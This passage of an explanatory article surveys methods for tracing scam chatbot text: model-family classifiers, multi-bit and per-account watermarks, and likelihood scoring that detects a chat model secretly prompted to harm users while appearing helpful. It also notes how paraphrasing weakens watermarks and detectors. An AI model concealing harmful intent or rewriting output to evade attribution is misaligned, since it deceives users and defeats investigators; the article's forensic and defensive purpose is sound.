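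The fixed list is another serious weakness. Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS only on GPT, Claude and Gemini, then tested it on seven models from other developers. It attributed 85% of Kimi-K2.6's texts to Claude and 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT. ATLAS could reject all three families, but it did so for at most 0.4% of any outside model's texts. This may be because some developers train on other companies' output. ATLAS identified the correct teacher family for all six models known to have been trained this way. But if Dana ran on DeepSeek, the investigator could mistakenly contact OpenAI.

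Likelihoods can reveal something about the prompt as well. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, gave a chat model a secret desire to harm the user, along with an instruction to act helpfully. Amram removed any answer that gave the secret away. A model without chat training then scored each remaining answer twice, after a description of an assistant with that secret and after a description of an ordinary assistant:

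$$\Lambda(x) = \log p(x\mid \text{secret}) - \log p(x\mid \text{ordinary})$$

This score, summed over 30 answers, separated the secretly harmful agent from one without the prompt with an AUC of 0.94. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 when Amram showed it the two candidate prompts and asked which one had produced each answer. The scoring model and the chat model could come from different developers.

This is good evidence that text retains traces of a prompt the scorer has never seen. The investigator would still need to describe the possible prompts beforehand and collect enough replies. In another of Amram's experiments, agents prompted to love owls or trains wrote sequences of numbers. The AUC was 0.62 for one sequence and 0.96 for thirty. Exact prompts are much more informative than descriptions. With exact prompts and the generating model's probabilities, ten answers were enough to perfectly separate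 even an owl-lover from an eagle-lover, while descriptions reached an AUC of only 0.82 on thirty text answers.

An investigator could use this approach to test whether Dana seems to have a hidden financial motive, but it wouldn't show whether she and Lukas share a prompt that nobody has guessed.

### Watermarks that carry a name

A company could also make its watermark identify more than the company. A multi-bit watermark carries a short message, such as a model's name or the time of generation. *BiMark* builds on an earlier scheme that works as follows:

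1. The key and the recent tokens select one bit of the message and divide the vocabulary into two halves.
2. If the bit is 0, the system favours one half. If it is 1, the system favours the other.
3. To read the message, the detector repeats the division for every token and counts which half the token came from. The majority decides each bit.

BiMark adds a random-looking coin flip, calculated from the key, so that the model's probabilities stay the same on average.

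The cost is length, because the bits have to share the tokens. Suppose each token votes for the correct value of its bit 65% of the time, the same share as in the earlier example with 130 green tokens out of 200. For a 90% chance of reading the whole message correctly, the text would need roughly these lengths:

| Message | Bits | Votes per bit | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 16 models | 4 | 39 | 160 |
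| One of 180 million accounts | 28 | 73 | 2,000 |

Dana's five replies could therefore carry the name of a model, but encoding her account number would take about ten times as much text. Error-correcting codes would reduce the text needed, though even an ideal code would need about 425 tokens to be reliable. A stronger watermark would also help, but it would make the writing somewhat worse.

Cohen and colleagues designed a multi-user watermark for cases such as a romance scam run by a bot that uses ChatGPT. A messaging platform that detects the bot can ban it, but the scammer can move to another platform. If the watermark links the text to the scammer's account with the model's provider, the provider can cut off the bot's access to the model on every platform.

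Giving every user a separate watermark key would make detection too slow. Cohen and colleagues put ChatGPT's user base at more than 180 million, so checking one text could take that many tests. They instead use two keys for each bit of the account number, one for 0 and one for 1, so a 28-bit number needs only 56 keys. The detector can recognise a passage as watermarked even when the passage is too short to identify the account.

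Several users might mix text from their accounts to hide who produced it. To handle this, Cohen and colleagues assign account numbers using a fingerprinting code, a technique that film distributors can use to trace leaked preview copies. It identifies at least one member of the group without accusing an innocent user, except with negligible probability. If there are *n* users and up to *c* of them cooperate, the number of sufficiently varied blocks of text needed grows in proportion to

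$$c^2\log^2(c)\,\log(n)$$

An account number would be more useful to the investigator than a match between prompts. If Dana and Lukas came from one account, the same customer would probably be responsible for both, even if one prompt described a nurse and the other a recruiter. This wouldn't be proof, because an app developer's account may serve thousands of people and criminals can steal access to someone else's. A gang could also open two accounts, so different account numbers wouldn't rule out a shared source. Adding account numbers to today's watermarks would make every ordinary customer's text traceable.

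### The same features, with different labels

Detection and identification overlap more than the opening argument suggests, because they can use some of the same features. The word counts, punctuation and sentence lengths that White and colleagues' classifier uses can also help to detect machine text if the training labels are "human" and "machine" instead of model names.

In Ko and colleagues' experiments, the traits that distinguish machines from people held up much better on unfamiliar material than the traits that distinguish one model family from another. On familiar material, ATLAS and four other trained methods identified the right family at least 99.5% of the time and detected machine text with an AUC above 0.999. On new subjects and newer model versions, their detection AUCs stayed between 0.968 and 0.998, but they identified the right family only 63% to 74% of the time.

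### Two claims about detectors

White and colleagues contrast their approach with DetectGPT, which they say requires access to model internals. That is fair if "internals" includes log-probabilities, since DetectGPT works best with those of the model being detected. But Mitchell and colleagues did not assume access to the model's weights or architecture, and DetectGPT and its successors can run with a substitute scoring model, though DetectGPT loses accuracy. For Dana and Lukas, the important difference is that DetectGPT cannot compare their prompts, whatever access it has.

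White and colleagues also describe paraphrasing as "fatal" to watermarks and to statistical detectors like DetectGPT unless these have specific defences. They tested their own matching method on rewritten chats, but don't report running a detector or watermark test on those chats.

Paraphrasing does not necessarily defeat statistical detectors. Mitchell and colleagues replaced short stretches of machine-written news with text from another model, a milder change than a full paraphrase. DetectGPT's AUC stayed above 0.8 with nearly a quarter of the text replaced. EchoPrompt was tested on a harder set that includes paraphrasing and other disguises. With Llama 3 8B as the substitute model, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both had an AUC of about 0.93, and EchoPrompt reached 0.99. These pooled figures may hide a worse result on paraphrased text alone.

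Changing the generator can reduce a detector's performance more than paraphrasing does. On unparaphrased texts from Ko and colleagues' new subjects and newer model versions, Fast-DetectGPT's AUC was 0.51.

The claim is closer to the truth for watermarks in short texts. Changing a quarter of the words cut OpenAI's detection rate to 17%, and thoroughly rewriting Dana's five replies would probably hide most watermarks. Watermarks survive editing better in longer texts and when they use a fixed word list, as Unigram does.

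If a second model rewrites all of Dana's replies, a detector should still label them machine-generated, but the rewriting can mislead a classifier meant to identify her base model.

### Using the methods in sequence

Each method can narrow the search for the next one. For Dana and Lukas, a sensible order would be:

1. Search both chats for identical phrases, payment addresses and unusual details. This costs almost nothing and could provide stronger evidence than any of the statistical tests.
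2. Run a detector on each account's combined replies. If one account is clearly a person and the other a bot, they are not the same agent. An uncertain result shouldn't end the investigation, because people working from a shared script can also leave matching text.
3. Ask the companies to test both sets of replies for watermarks. A positive result shortens the list of possible base models, while a negative one leaves it almost unchanged.
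4. Use a classifier to estimate the base model, with "none of these" as a possible answer.
5. Steer Dana towards remote work and deposits, then compare her new replies with Lukas's saved ones using the matching test.

A shared base model is better evidence if few other bots use it. If a share *q* of scam bots use the model, and unrelated operators choose independently, the chance that both accounts use it is *q* if they are the same agent and *q*² if they aren't. Finding the same model behind both therefore multiplies the odds of a match by

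$$\frac{q}{q^2} = \frac{1}{q}$$

A model behind half of all scam bots only doubles the odds, while one behind a fiftieth multiplies them by 50.

Suppose the investigator starts with a 1% chance of a match and correctly finds that both accounts use the same model, which a fifth of scam bots use. The chance rises to about 5%, and a flag from the matching test then raises it to about 16%. Multiplying the two results doesn't count the shared model twice, because White and colleagues measured the test's false positive rate on pairs with the same base model.

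At 16%, the investigator has a reason to ask both platforms not to delete their account records. Those records, or a model provider's logs if it kept any, could show who controlled the accounts.
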